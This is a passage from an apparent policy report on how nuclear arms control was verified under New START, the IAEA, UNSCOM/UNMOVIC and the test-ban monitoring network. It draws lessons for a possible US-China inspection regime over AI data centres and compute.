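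Each side watched the pace of the other's inspections. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Rose Gottemoeller, then acting head of arms control at the State Department, told reporters in 2012 that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one about a day later.

### Accusations that nobody could settle

Counting worked well as long as the two sides agreed on what to count. They had more trouble when they disagreed about what a treaty allowed or what a weapon could do.

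The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. It required new early-warning radars to stand near a country's borders and face outwards, so that they would be of little use for defending the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it broke the treaty. For those six years Washington had good evidence of a violation, but no court or other body could rule on it. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, after giving the required six months' notice.

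The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres, and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Russia put the disputed missile on display in January 2019, but nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August.

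A similar dispute arose under New START after the United States converted some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers so they would no longer count towards the treaty's limits. FAS's *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* reports that Russia said it could not verify that the converted launchers would stay non-nuclear. The treaty did not require the changes to be irreversible, and Washington said it had followed the agreed procedures. The matter went to the commission, which could only keep discussing it.

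AI is likely to produce more disputes about capability than about numbers. Inspectors could count the chips in a Chinese data centre fairly easily, but a dispute over whether a model there could plan a cyberattack would be more like the one over the Russian missile's range.

### The end of inspections and of the treaty

In August 2022, after both sides had paused inspections because of the pandemic, Russia refused to let them resume. It said that sanctions and travel restrictions over the war in Ukraine kept its inspectors out of the United States. American officials replied that Russia had "everything it needs" to inspect there, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission in Egypt, and it later refused to reschedule because of American statements and actions about the war, the Arms Control Association reported.

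In January 2023, Washington formally accused Russia of breaking New START, the first time it had done so, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). On 28 February, Russia told the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then began withholding its own data in March and its notifications in June, and stopped allowing Russian inspections.

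A simpler arrangement, based on notifications, survived. The U.S. State Department (2023) said it would continue to notify Russia of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. These notices reveal little and help prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack. This is a good reason for Washington and Beijing to keep the AI incident channel separate from any later inspection agreement, so that warnings can continue if inspections stop.

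Russia still promised to stay within New START's limits. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. With satellites, the United States could rule out a large build-up but could not count the warheads inside a missile. The department did not consider the possible excess a threat to American national security.

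New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for longer and that Trump turned him down. But according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, the Kremlin says it never received an answer.

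#### Adding China

The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China. Beijing has traditionally refused to join until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, because its arsenal is much smaller (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?*, 2026). Russia wants to count British and French weapons, so an agreement could soon involve five countries.

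Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement included no steps to limit weapons. Xi did not repeat China's demand that the other two cut their arsenals first, which may mean China is becoming more flexible. But Trump said that morning that when he asks Chinese officials for restraint, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

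Earlier talks between the United States and China give little reason for optimism. The two governments met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to meet again because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The five main nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010, which the Arms Control Association says has produced no tangible results on arms control.

### Whether equality made it work

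New START gave both sides the same rights, which seemed fair because their arsenals were similar. Up to eighteen inspections a year exposed each side to roughly the same degree, and if one side refused them, the other could do the same. This equality was not enough to save the treaty, though, and Russia stopped the inspections in a dispute over Ukraine while the two arsenals were still about equal.

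Rivals can also cooperate when they are not equals. The United States was well ahead when it shared the locks, and it later worked with China on nuclear science and safety. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the United States as pre-eminent in every area of that work and China as a latecomer eager to learn. The leader in such a pair also benefits, because the knowledge it shares makes its rival safer.

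A state that trails in a technology is likely to be less enthusiastic when the leading state proposes limits than when it shares what it has learned. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

#### Why equal rules would work differently for AI

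Identical inspection rights would not expose the United States and China equally. Suppose the United States had 60 large data centres, China had 20, and each could make ten inspections a year. The Americans could visit half of China's sites, while the Chinese could visit only a sixth of America's. China would need 30 visits to cover half of the American sites. Washington would probably object, because those visits would take Chinese engineers into the data centres with the better technology.

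Something like the covers on the warheads could partly solve this problem. If inspectors could confirm how many chips a data centre had without seeing how they were connected, the leading state would risk less by allowing extra inspections. The two sides could then base the number of inspections on the number of sites. This would be harder to do for tests of what a model can do, because the capabilities being tested are themselves the sensitive information.

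Small-scale cheating would also be more serious in AI than in nuclear arms control. Fifty extra warheads made little difference to either side, but one hidden training run might produce a model that put its owner ahead. Inspectors who visited ten sites a year and missed most minor violations would therefore not be good enough.

This helps explain why New START seems to contradict Gan's finding that a pause is harder to keep between evenly matched countries. Gan assumes that getting ahead brings an advantage, but the United States and Russia could not escape the threat of each other's nuclear weapons by building a few more. Having similar arsenals made their inspections fairer, but their agreement was stable partly because neither could win by cheating a little. Washington and Beijing may not be able to count on that in AI, even if China catches up.

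### The four questions for near-equal rivals

Under New START, both countries learned things they could not have found out alone. The State Department says the treaty's data exchanges and inspections provided information about Russian forces that satellites could not. Russia could already learn a lot from published American budgets and congressional hearings, so Washington may have gained more new information from the treaty. Neither country was clearly the weaker member, so New START provides little evidence about whether inspections help a weaker member.

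New START's inspection rules seem to have protected secrets fairly well, since inspectors could count warheads without examining their design. But the treaty set no limit on warheads in storage or on short-range nuclear weapons, so inspectors had no right to count them. An AI agreement that ignored unused chips would be much weaker, because a government could install them in a secret data centre.

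Officials followed the written procedures on routine matters even when relations were poor. In serious disputes, each government could block any decision it disliked. This veto protected Russia from being outvoted, but it also meant a government with a valid complaint could only keep arguing, retaliate or leave.

The United States left the ABM and INF treaties, and Russia suspended New START, when they disliked the outcomes. By suspending the treaty, Russia lost the American data and inspections it had received in return for its own. The threat of losing this access can discourage a rival from leaving only while it values what it learns more than what it hides, which Russia evidently did not after the invasion of Ukraine.

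## Nuclear inspection by international bodies: the IAEA and the Iraq inspectors

Washington and Moscow had nobody to rule on their accusations against each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a coordinating body in Vienna with about 180 members, can rule on accusations about most countries' nuclear material, but the countries with the most nuclear weapons do not have to let its inspectors in. Proposals for an international AI inspectorate often use the IAEA as their model. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and worked at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

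### An unequal bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get the weapons. The treaty text, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, does not require them to accept any inspections, although all five have volunteered some sites for inspection.

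In return, every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology and to assistance in developing it. All members also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline and assigned nobody to check. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto any amendment. The other members once had some leverage because they could let the treaty lapse after 25 years, but they gave this up in 1995 by agreeing to extend it indefinitely.

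Copying the NPT's bargain exactly would do little for rivals in AI. Suppose a treaty let any country that had trained a very capable model before 2027 continue, barred other countries from training one, and sent inspectors only to those other countries. The United States and China would both be exempt, so neither would learn anything about the other from the inspections. The NPT left Washington and Moscow with the same gap, which they filled with bilateral inspections.

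### How an inspection works

Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA. The terms follow a model the agency published in 1972, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*.

The state first sends the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material, along with the layout of each plant, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. The state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises and let inspectors read them there.

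The state then accounts for its nuclear material by dividing its plants into areas and reporting what enters and leaves each one. Suppose an area starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and sends out 100. It should now hold 520. If the operators measure everything and find 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause may be theft or only slight measurement errors, so the IAEA has to state the margin of error along with the missing amount.

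Measurement error matters more in a big plant. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handled 800 kilograms a year and its measurements were accurate to 1 per cent, a bomb's worth could disappear without inspectors being sure that anything was missing.

Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether someone has opened a container, and the state has to agree to both. On a routine visit, inspectors check the records, collect samples and take their own measurements, for which they can use their own equipment. They may go only to points that the state and the IAEA have agreed on beforehand, and they may not operate the plant themselves. The state's officials may accompany them. Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, though they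 can make some visits unannounced. At a reactor, routine visits can take up no more than 50 days of one inspector's time a year.

The IAEA tells the state what it has concluded. If there is a problem, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. After giving the state a reasonable chance to explain, the Board can act if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. The Board does not have to prove diversion, so a state cannot escape a finding by locking inspectors out. The state can take most other disputes to three arbitrators, but not a dispute over this finding. The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council.

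#### Looking for what a state has not declared

Accounting can check only the material that a state declares. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. According to the IAEA's summary for 2024, 182 states had full inspection agreements, and 137 of them had also accepted a protocol. The agency was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states. In another 61, it could confirm this only for the declared material.

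Uranium leaves traces, which greatly helps nuclear inspectors find hidden work. According to a 2025 IAEA statement, inspectors visited three undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each.

A hidden training run leaves no dust for inspectors to sample, but an AI inspector could still use the kind of accounting that nuclear inspectors apply to nuclear material. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and its operator could declare how it used them. If the declared jobs added up to 70 million, the inspector would ask about the other two million. But the inspector would have to trust the operator's description of the declared jobs, whereas a laboratory can identify plutonium from a sample.

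### Who holds the data, and who may inspect

Under the model agreement, the IAEA may not pass what its inspectors learn to any state, and only staff who need the information for their work may see it. Staff may not take instructions from any government. This is close to an arrangement in which an international body examines secret information and tells its members only what it concluded.

The exception is the Board, which can receive specific details when it needs them to do its job. Its members are governments, and they pass information on. In June 2026, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) drew on a confidential IAEA report about Iran. An AI body that sent its board a detailed account of a suspicious model should expect the details to reach the board members' intelligence services and then the newspapers.

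States can also refuse individual inspectors. The director general sends the state each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. It can also object later, even after an inspector has been visiting for years. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Board can take up the matter. In September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several inspectors. The IAEA said they made up about a third of its most experienced team there.

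In an AI body, China could use the same right to keep out American engineers it suspected of reporting to Washington, and the United States could keep out Chinese engineers for the same reason. Each refusal would reduce the risk of spying, but most of the qualified engineers would come from those two countries, so the remaining inspectors might miss more.

### Where power sits

The IAEA's Statute reserves seats on its Board of Governors for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The outgoing Board picks the ten most advanced members, plus the most advanced member in any region those ten leave out. All the members elect another 22. Every governor has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions.

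A technologically advanced country therefore gets a permanent seat but no veto. A similar rule for AI would give both the United States and China seats from the start, and would keep China from losing its seat in an election dominated by American allies. The drawback is that existing members judge which countries are advanced, so a country that caught up quickly might wait years to be recognized.

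The IAEA sets members' contributions on a scale similar to that of the United Nations, and the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget, so the United States can't decide it alone, but a late American payment harms the agency much more than any other member's. A member that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote.

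Information may matter more than either. Under the Statute, members should give the IAEA whatever information they judge to be helpful. The agency has no intelligence service, so governments that have one can decide which suspicions reach the inspectors. In the early 1990s, the IAEA's own samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared, and American satellite photographs pointed to two sites where it might be hiding the waste. Without the photographs, the samples would still have raised the question, but the inspectors would not have known where to look. A country whose secret sites did not interest the US government would have been less likely to be caught.

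The last step is the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT also have vetoes. The IAEA can establish that a state has broken its obligations, but any one of the five can block new UN sanctions against that state.

### What UNSCOM found in Iraq

Inspectors had much greater powers in Iraq after it lost the Gulf War. In 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

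UNSCOM destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 it got Iraq to admit that it had run a biological weapons programme. The inspectors had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. As with the coffee exporters, the useful records were those kept by trading partners.

In March 1999 a UN panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated", although serious gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly assessing their own work. They seem to have been right, however, because American-led searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

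The inspectors depended on governments from the start. Their success had always come from leads such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992). Governments also lent UNSCOM many of its experts and much of its equipment.

### Two kinds of eavesdropping

UNSCOM's leaders knew about one kind of eavesdropping. Some inspectors carried scanners to pick up radio messages from the Iraqi security units that were moving weapons and documents out of the inspectors' way. Time reported that Israel's intelligence agency supplied the scanners and that the British deciphered the recordings. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis in 1996 and 1997, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999).

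The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening for hidden weapons would also learn how he protected himself. Gellman (1999) reported that UN secretary-general Kofi Annan thought he had convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped collect material for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials admitted receiving information but called it a by-product of the inspections.

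The other operation had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's camera network grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Two months after his first report, Gellman wrote that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave messages.

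The intercepts dealt mostly with ordinary military business, which helped American war planners but not UNSCOM. Gellman's sources said that the CIA had told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the antennas but that Washington had hidden them from both of the men who ran the commission. American officials knew that discovery could discredit international inspections, but they judged the risk low and the information worth it. In fact, some of UNSCOM's technicians noticed strange transmissions, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that Americans were running a listening operation from the UN building.

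Gellman relied on unnamed officials and documents. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. The White House would not say whether it had withheld information from UNSCOM. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes the White House spokesman as saying that everything the United States did was to support the inspectors.

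UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq had refused to let it return, so the reports alone did not end the inspections. But Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and it could now cite American newspapers to support that claim. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility.

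If Gellman was right, UNSCOM's weak point was its equipment. Even with perfectly loyal inspectors, it could still have carried American antennas into Iraq. An AI body would run the same risk if it installed borrowed American monitoring software in Chinese data centres. Letting Chinese engineers examine the software first would help, but Iraqi engineers could examine the relay stations, and that does not seem to have been enough.

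### How UNMOVIC changed the rules

The 1999 panel advised the UN to use its own employees as inspectors wherever possible. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The UN hired UNMOVIC's inspectors on its own contracts and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue, so inspectors no longer drew salaries from their home governments. UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them inspection findings in exchange.

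UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003. Its inspectors found missiles that could fly farther than the Security Council allowed, and they supervised the destruction of many of them. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fakes. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, wanted several more months for inspections, but the United States, which was sure that Iraq was hiding weapons, invaded.

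The inspectors were more accurate about Iraq's weapons than the intelligence agencies whose tips they had followed, which is the strongest evidence in the Iraq case for an independent staff. The case offers little evidence that such a staff can restrain a powerful member, since the United States went to war without waiting for the inspectors to finish.

Blix's rule that inspectors give intelligence agencies nothing in return may also lead those agencies to offer fewer tips. American intelligence might tell an AI body about a suspicious Chinese data centre once, but without learning what the inspectors found, it could not judge whether its source was reliable.

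### Removing the head of a secretariat

A powerful member state can also put pressure on the head of an inspection body. In 2002 José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, was trying to persuade Iraq to join, which would have brought his inspectors into the country. The United States, the organisation's largest funder, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani believed his plans for Iraq were the real reason.

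On 22 April 2002, the members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. They had reappointed him unanimously two years earlier. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then he had been replaced. The United States had no special vote. It needed only to persuade about half of the members present and leave most of the others unwilling to object.

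A powerful state's attempt to remove the head of an international body does not always work. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA when it exposed the Niger documents, wanted a third term in 2005. The United States opposed him, found little support and gave up. It is hard to say why he kept his post and the other man did not, but ElBaradei was far better known by then, and the invasion had proved him right. The head of a new AI body would have neither advantage in the first few years.

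### Iran and the IAEA

Iran's agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 1974. In 2015 Iran also accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium. The IAEA estimates that this could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

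On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in by bombing nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. By November 2025 they had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, the IAEA (2025) told its Board. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The only plant inspectors had visited by mid-November was the Bushehr power station, and nobody outside Iran could confirm where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone.

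#### Whether war suspends inspections

Iran argues that its safeguards agreement with the IAEA has no rules for wartime. In a note that Mehr News published in September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna also complained that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had not condemned attacks on sites under IAEA inspection. The IAEA (2025) says that a state cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

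The model agreement supports the IAEA on this point, but in unusual circumstances it lets a state such as Iran restrict access for longer than normal, provided that the state promptly works out with the IAEA how inspectors can still do their job. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an arrangement of this kind in Cairo in September 2025. Iran says that European hostility and a critical Board resolution that November ended it. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reported that Grossi wants to revive it.

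Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, gave another reason for refusing access on 15 November 2026. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, he said the IAEA probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. There is no evidence that this is Grossi's purpose, but Iran has good reason to worry about the effect, because an inspector who reported that the uranium in a particular tunnel was intact would also reveal that the bombs had missed it.

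Confidentiality helps less in Iran's case than in most inspections. The kind of harmless inspection Coe and Vaynman describe, which reveals only whether a state is complying, is hardly possible. The IAEA could hardly reassure its Board without saying whether the uranium still exists and whether Iran can reach it, and Iran's enemies would like to know the same things. A hidden stock of advanced chips would raise the same problem if Washington or Beijing ever threatened to bomb the other's data centres.

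#### From the Board to the Security Council

In November 2025 the Board told Iran to report on its uranium without delay. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, 12 abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, Radio Farda reported. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions. Both times, the other members outvoted China and Russia, which in effect have permanent seats on the Board.

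The Council put Iran on its agenda in October by 11 votes to two, with Russia and China again opposed. They could not veto the meeting because a vote on the agenda is procedural, but they could still veto any new sanctions.

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal found a way around the Security Council veto. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA Board that November treated the old resolutions as back in force. Iran says that their return had no legal basis and that some permanent members agree. The procedure stopped Russia and China from formally blocking the sanctions, but it could not make them enforce sanctions they did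 not recognise.

By mid-November 2026 the two sides were no closer. The IAEA's report of 13 November proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Two days later Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's demands had been met. Grossi has said that remote monitoring shows no sign of rebuilding there, but satellites cannot measure how much uranium is underground.

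### The four questions for an international inspectorate

The IAEA gives weaker states information they could never gather alone. A country with no satellites, for example, can find out whether its neighbour's declared uranium is where it should be. It learns far less about the five nuclear-weapon states, because they choose which of their sites the inspectors see. The IAEA therefore reduces the imbalance in information among the inspected countries, but the imbalance between them and the five remains largely unchanged.

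The IAEA has strong written rules for protecting secrets, and UNSCOM's experience shows why such rules have to cover equipment and borrowed staff as well as inspectors' reports. UNMOVIC addressed the problem of borrowed staff, but it worked in Iraq for less than four months, so its rules were tested for less time than UNSCOM's.

The Board followed its written procedure in the votes on Iran, and two of the world's strongest states lost. This is better evidence for Keohane's side than anything in the bilateral cases. But the United States was on the winning side each time, so the votes do not show what the Board would do against American wishes. ElBaradei's reappointment suggests that the Board can occasionally resist those wishes, though members of a similar body gave way to them when they voted against Bustani.

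The United States, the strongest member, disregarded inspectors' findings when it invaded Iraq in 2003 and when it left the Iran deal in 2018. It kept its seat on the IAEA Board and its veto in the Security Council both times. Weaker states have also avoided inspection. The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and its inspection agreement ends when its membership does. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Iran has remained a member but shut inspectors out of the sites that matter most.

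## Shared monitoring: the nuclear test-ban network and the Open Skies flights

A government can shut inspectors out of a building, as Iran has, but it can't stop a large underground explosion from shaking the ground in other countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, relies on this for monitoring. It provides for a body in Vienna, the CTBTO, that records signs of explosions around the world and gives every member the same data. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, similarly gave its members access to the same aerial photographs. The IAEA, by contrast, generally may not tell one state what its inspectors have learned about another.

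### From the sensor to the member state

When it is complete, the test-ban network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries, and about 90 per cent of them are already running, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. Sixteen are laboratories that analyse radioactive samples. The other 321 are monitoring stations, which CTBTO divides into four types:

| Type of station | Planned number | What it records |
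|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary and 120 auxiliary) | Shock waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at half the stations, radioactive gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound waves in the air that are too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |

Suppose a country secretly sets off a nuclear device in a tunnel, with the force of 2,000 tonnes of TNT. Within minutes the shock reaches a seismic station in a neighbouring country. The neighbour owns and runs the station, but the CTBTO certifies a station only if it continuously sends data that nobody can secretly alter. The neighbour could switch the station off, but stations elsewhere would still pick up the shock.

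Monitoring stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, either directly or through an office in the host country. Primary seismic stations send data continuously, and auxiliary ones send it when the Centre requests it. Computers at the Centre combine the signals to work out where and when an event happened, and analysts check the result. The Centre then lists the event with its margins of error. It also screens out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, and scores each event on how well it fits the screening criteria.

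Governments can get the raw data as well as the lists. Under the treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023), they are entitled to "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to everything the network records. A country with few seismologists can ask the Centre's experts to help identify the source of an event, usually at no cost. But the Centre has to make the answer available to all members, so if a small country asked about a suspicious event in China, the Chinese government could read the reply.

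### Why the members judge

The protocol leaves "final judgements" about any event to the member states, so the Centre does not announce that a country has carried out a nuclear test. This makes sense because some of the best evidence may come from a government's own satellites or sensors, which the treaty allows members to use. If the staff ruled without that evidence, they might clear a state that had cheated, but if they relied on it, they would depend on whichever government supplied it. Staff who publish only measurements also give powerful members less reason to seek their removal, as the United States did with José Bustani at the chemical weapons organisation. The disadvantage is that a country without experts receives a lot of data but no verdict.

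#### What states with their own sensors can add

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the smallest, as the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, points out in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026). The first test, on 9 October 2006, shows what a state with its own sensors can add. The network's seismometers located the explosion, but ground vibrations alone could not prove that it was nuclear. On 16 October, American intelligence officials announced that air samples collected five days earlier contained radioactive debris, and put the explosion at less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The network's own radioactive evidence came about two weeks after the test, from traces of xenon gas at a station in northern Canada. The United States could send an aircraft to look for debris, while the network had to wait for the wind to carry gas to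 its stations. Other governments soon heard the American conclusion, but they could not examine the samples.

The network's evidence matched the American evidence in that case, but the two conflict over an event on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, China's historic test site. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that American officials attribute a magnitude 2.75 signal, recorded in Kazakhstan, to a nuclear test. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a large underground cavity had probably muffled the explosion. Floyd replied that the CTBTO had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of the site. China called the accusation "outright lies".

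A cavity muffles a test because the blast spreads out before it hits the rock. The network can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. If a cavity reduced the signal to a tenth, a test of 5,000 tonnes would be no easier to detect than an ordinary one of 500. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the designers originally aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes. He said the network will become more sensitive but will never detect explosions close to zero, which the treaty also bans.

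The United States is working on this gap by itself. Its air force has a centre that looks for nuclear explosions, and Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment meant to make muffled tests easier to recognise. A government that received the same recordings as Washington but had never run such an experiment would find them harder to interpret.

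Even with better analysis, the American reading may be wrong. Officials in Washington cite the alleged Chinese test as a reason for the United States to resume testing, so they have a motive to interpret a doubtful signal as an explosion. Other governments can check such claims against public satellite images and national seismic networks, which *Putting the CTBT into practice* recommends as supplements to the CTBTO's data. Those governments can show that the American evidence is weak, but they may not be able to show what happened.

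### How an inspection vote would work

An inspection might settle such a dispute. The treaty text, in Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), lets any member request one, using the network's data, lawfully obtained evidence of its own, or both. If the treaty were in force, a new American accusation against China would go through these steps:

1. Washington sends its evidence to the CTBTO, which asks China for an explanation. China has 72 hours to reply.
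2. The Executive Council, a group of 51 member states, decides within 96 hours of the request. The United States and China can take part in the discussion but not vote.
3. If at least 30 members vote in favour, inspectors arrive within six days of the original request. The deadlines are short because aftershocks die down and radioactive gases decay.
4. Up to 40 inspectors, none of them American or Chinese, search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 60 days. The Council can allow another 70.
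5. All members receive the report, and the Council considers whether China broke the treaty.

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so the request fails if 22 of the 51 members do not support it. North America and Western Europe have ten seats between them, so a request from the United States would need at least 20 votes from other regions. This protects China from an inspection that only American allies want. China would have no veto, but Russia and other friendly governments might well gather enough abstentions to block the request.

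An inspection is harder to stop once it has begun. After the team's first progress report, due within 25 days, the work continues unless a majority of the whole Council votes to end it. China could object to individual inspectors in advance, but FAS's *The International Monitoring System and International Data Centre Functions* reproduces a rule that would prevent China from removing anyone from the team after receiving notice of the inspection.

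The Council can also punish frivolous or abusive requests, for example by making the accuser pay for the preparations or by suspending its right to request inspections. These penalties discourage states from using inspections to look for military secrets, but they might also deter a poor country that has an honest suspicion but weak evidence.

The strongest states would usually have seats. At least a third of each region's seats go to countries chosen for their relevant nuclear capabilities, and a region can also consider how many stations a country hosts or how much it pays. Another seat in each region rotates in alphabetical order, so even the smallest members would get a turn.

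### A treaty that has not taken effect

No inspection has ever taken place, because the treaty is not in force. It can enter into force only after 44 listed countries, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s, ratify it. Nine have not done so, including the United States, China, Russia, India and North Korea, and any one of them can keep the treaty out of force. Until it enters into force, the CTBTO can only practise inspections, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, did in Namibia in autumn 2026.

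Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, saying that it wanted parity with the United States, which had signed but never ratified. It kept its stations in the network, and the last of its 32 facilities received its certificate that December, after the withdrawal. Floyd says that Russia still sends its data to Vienna, where all 188 signatories can use them.

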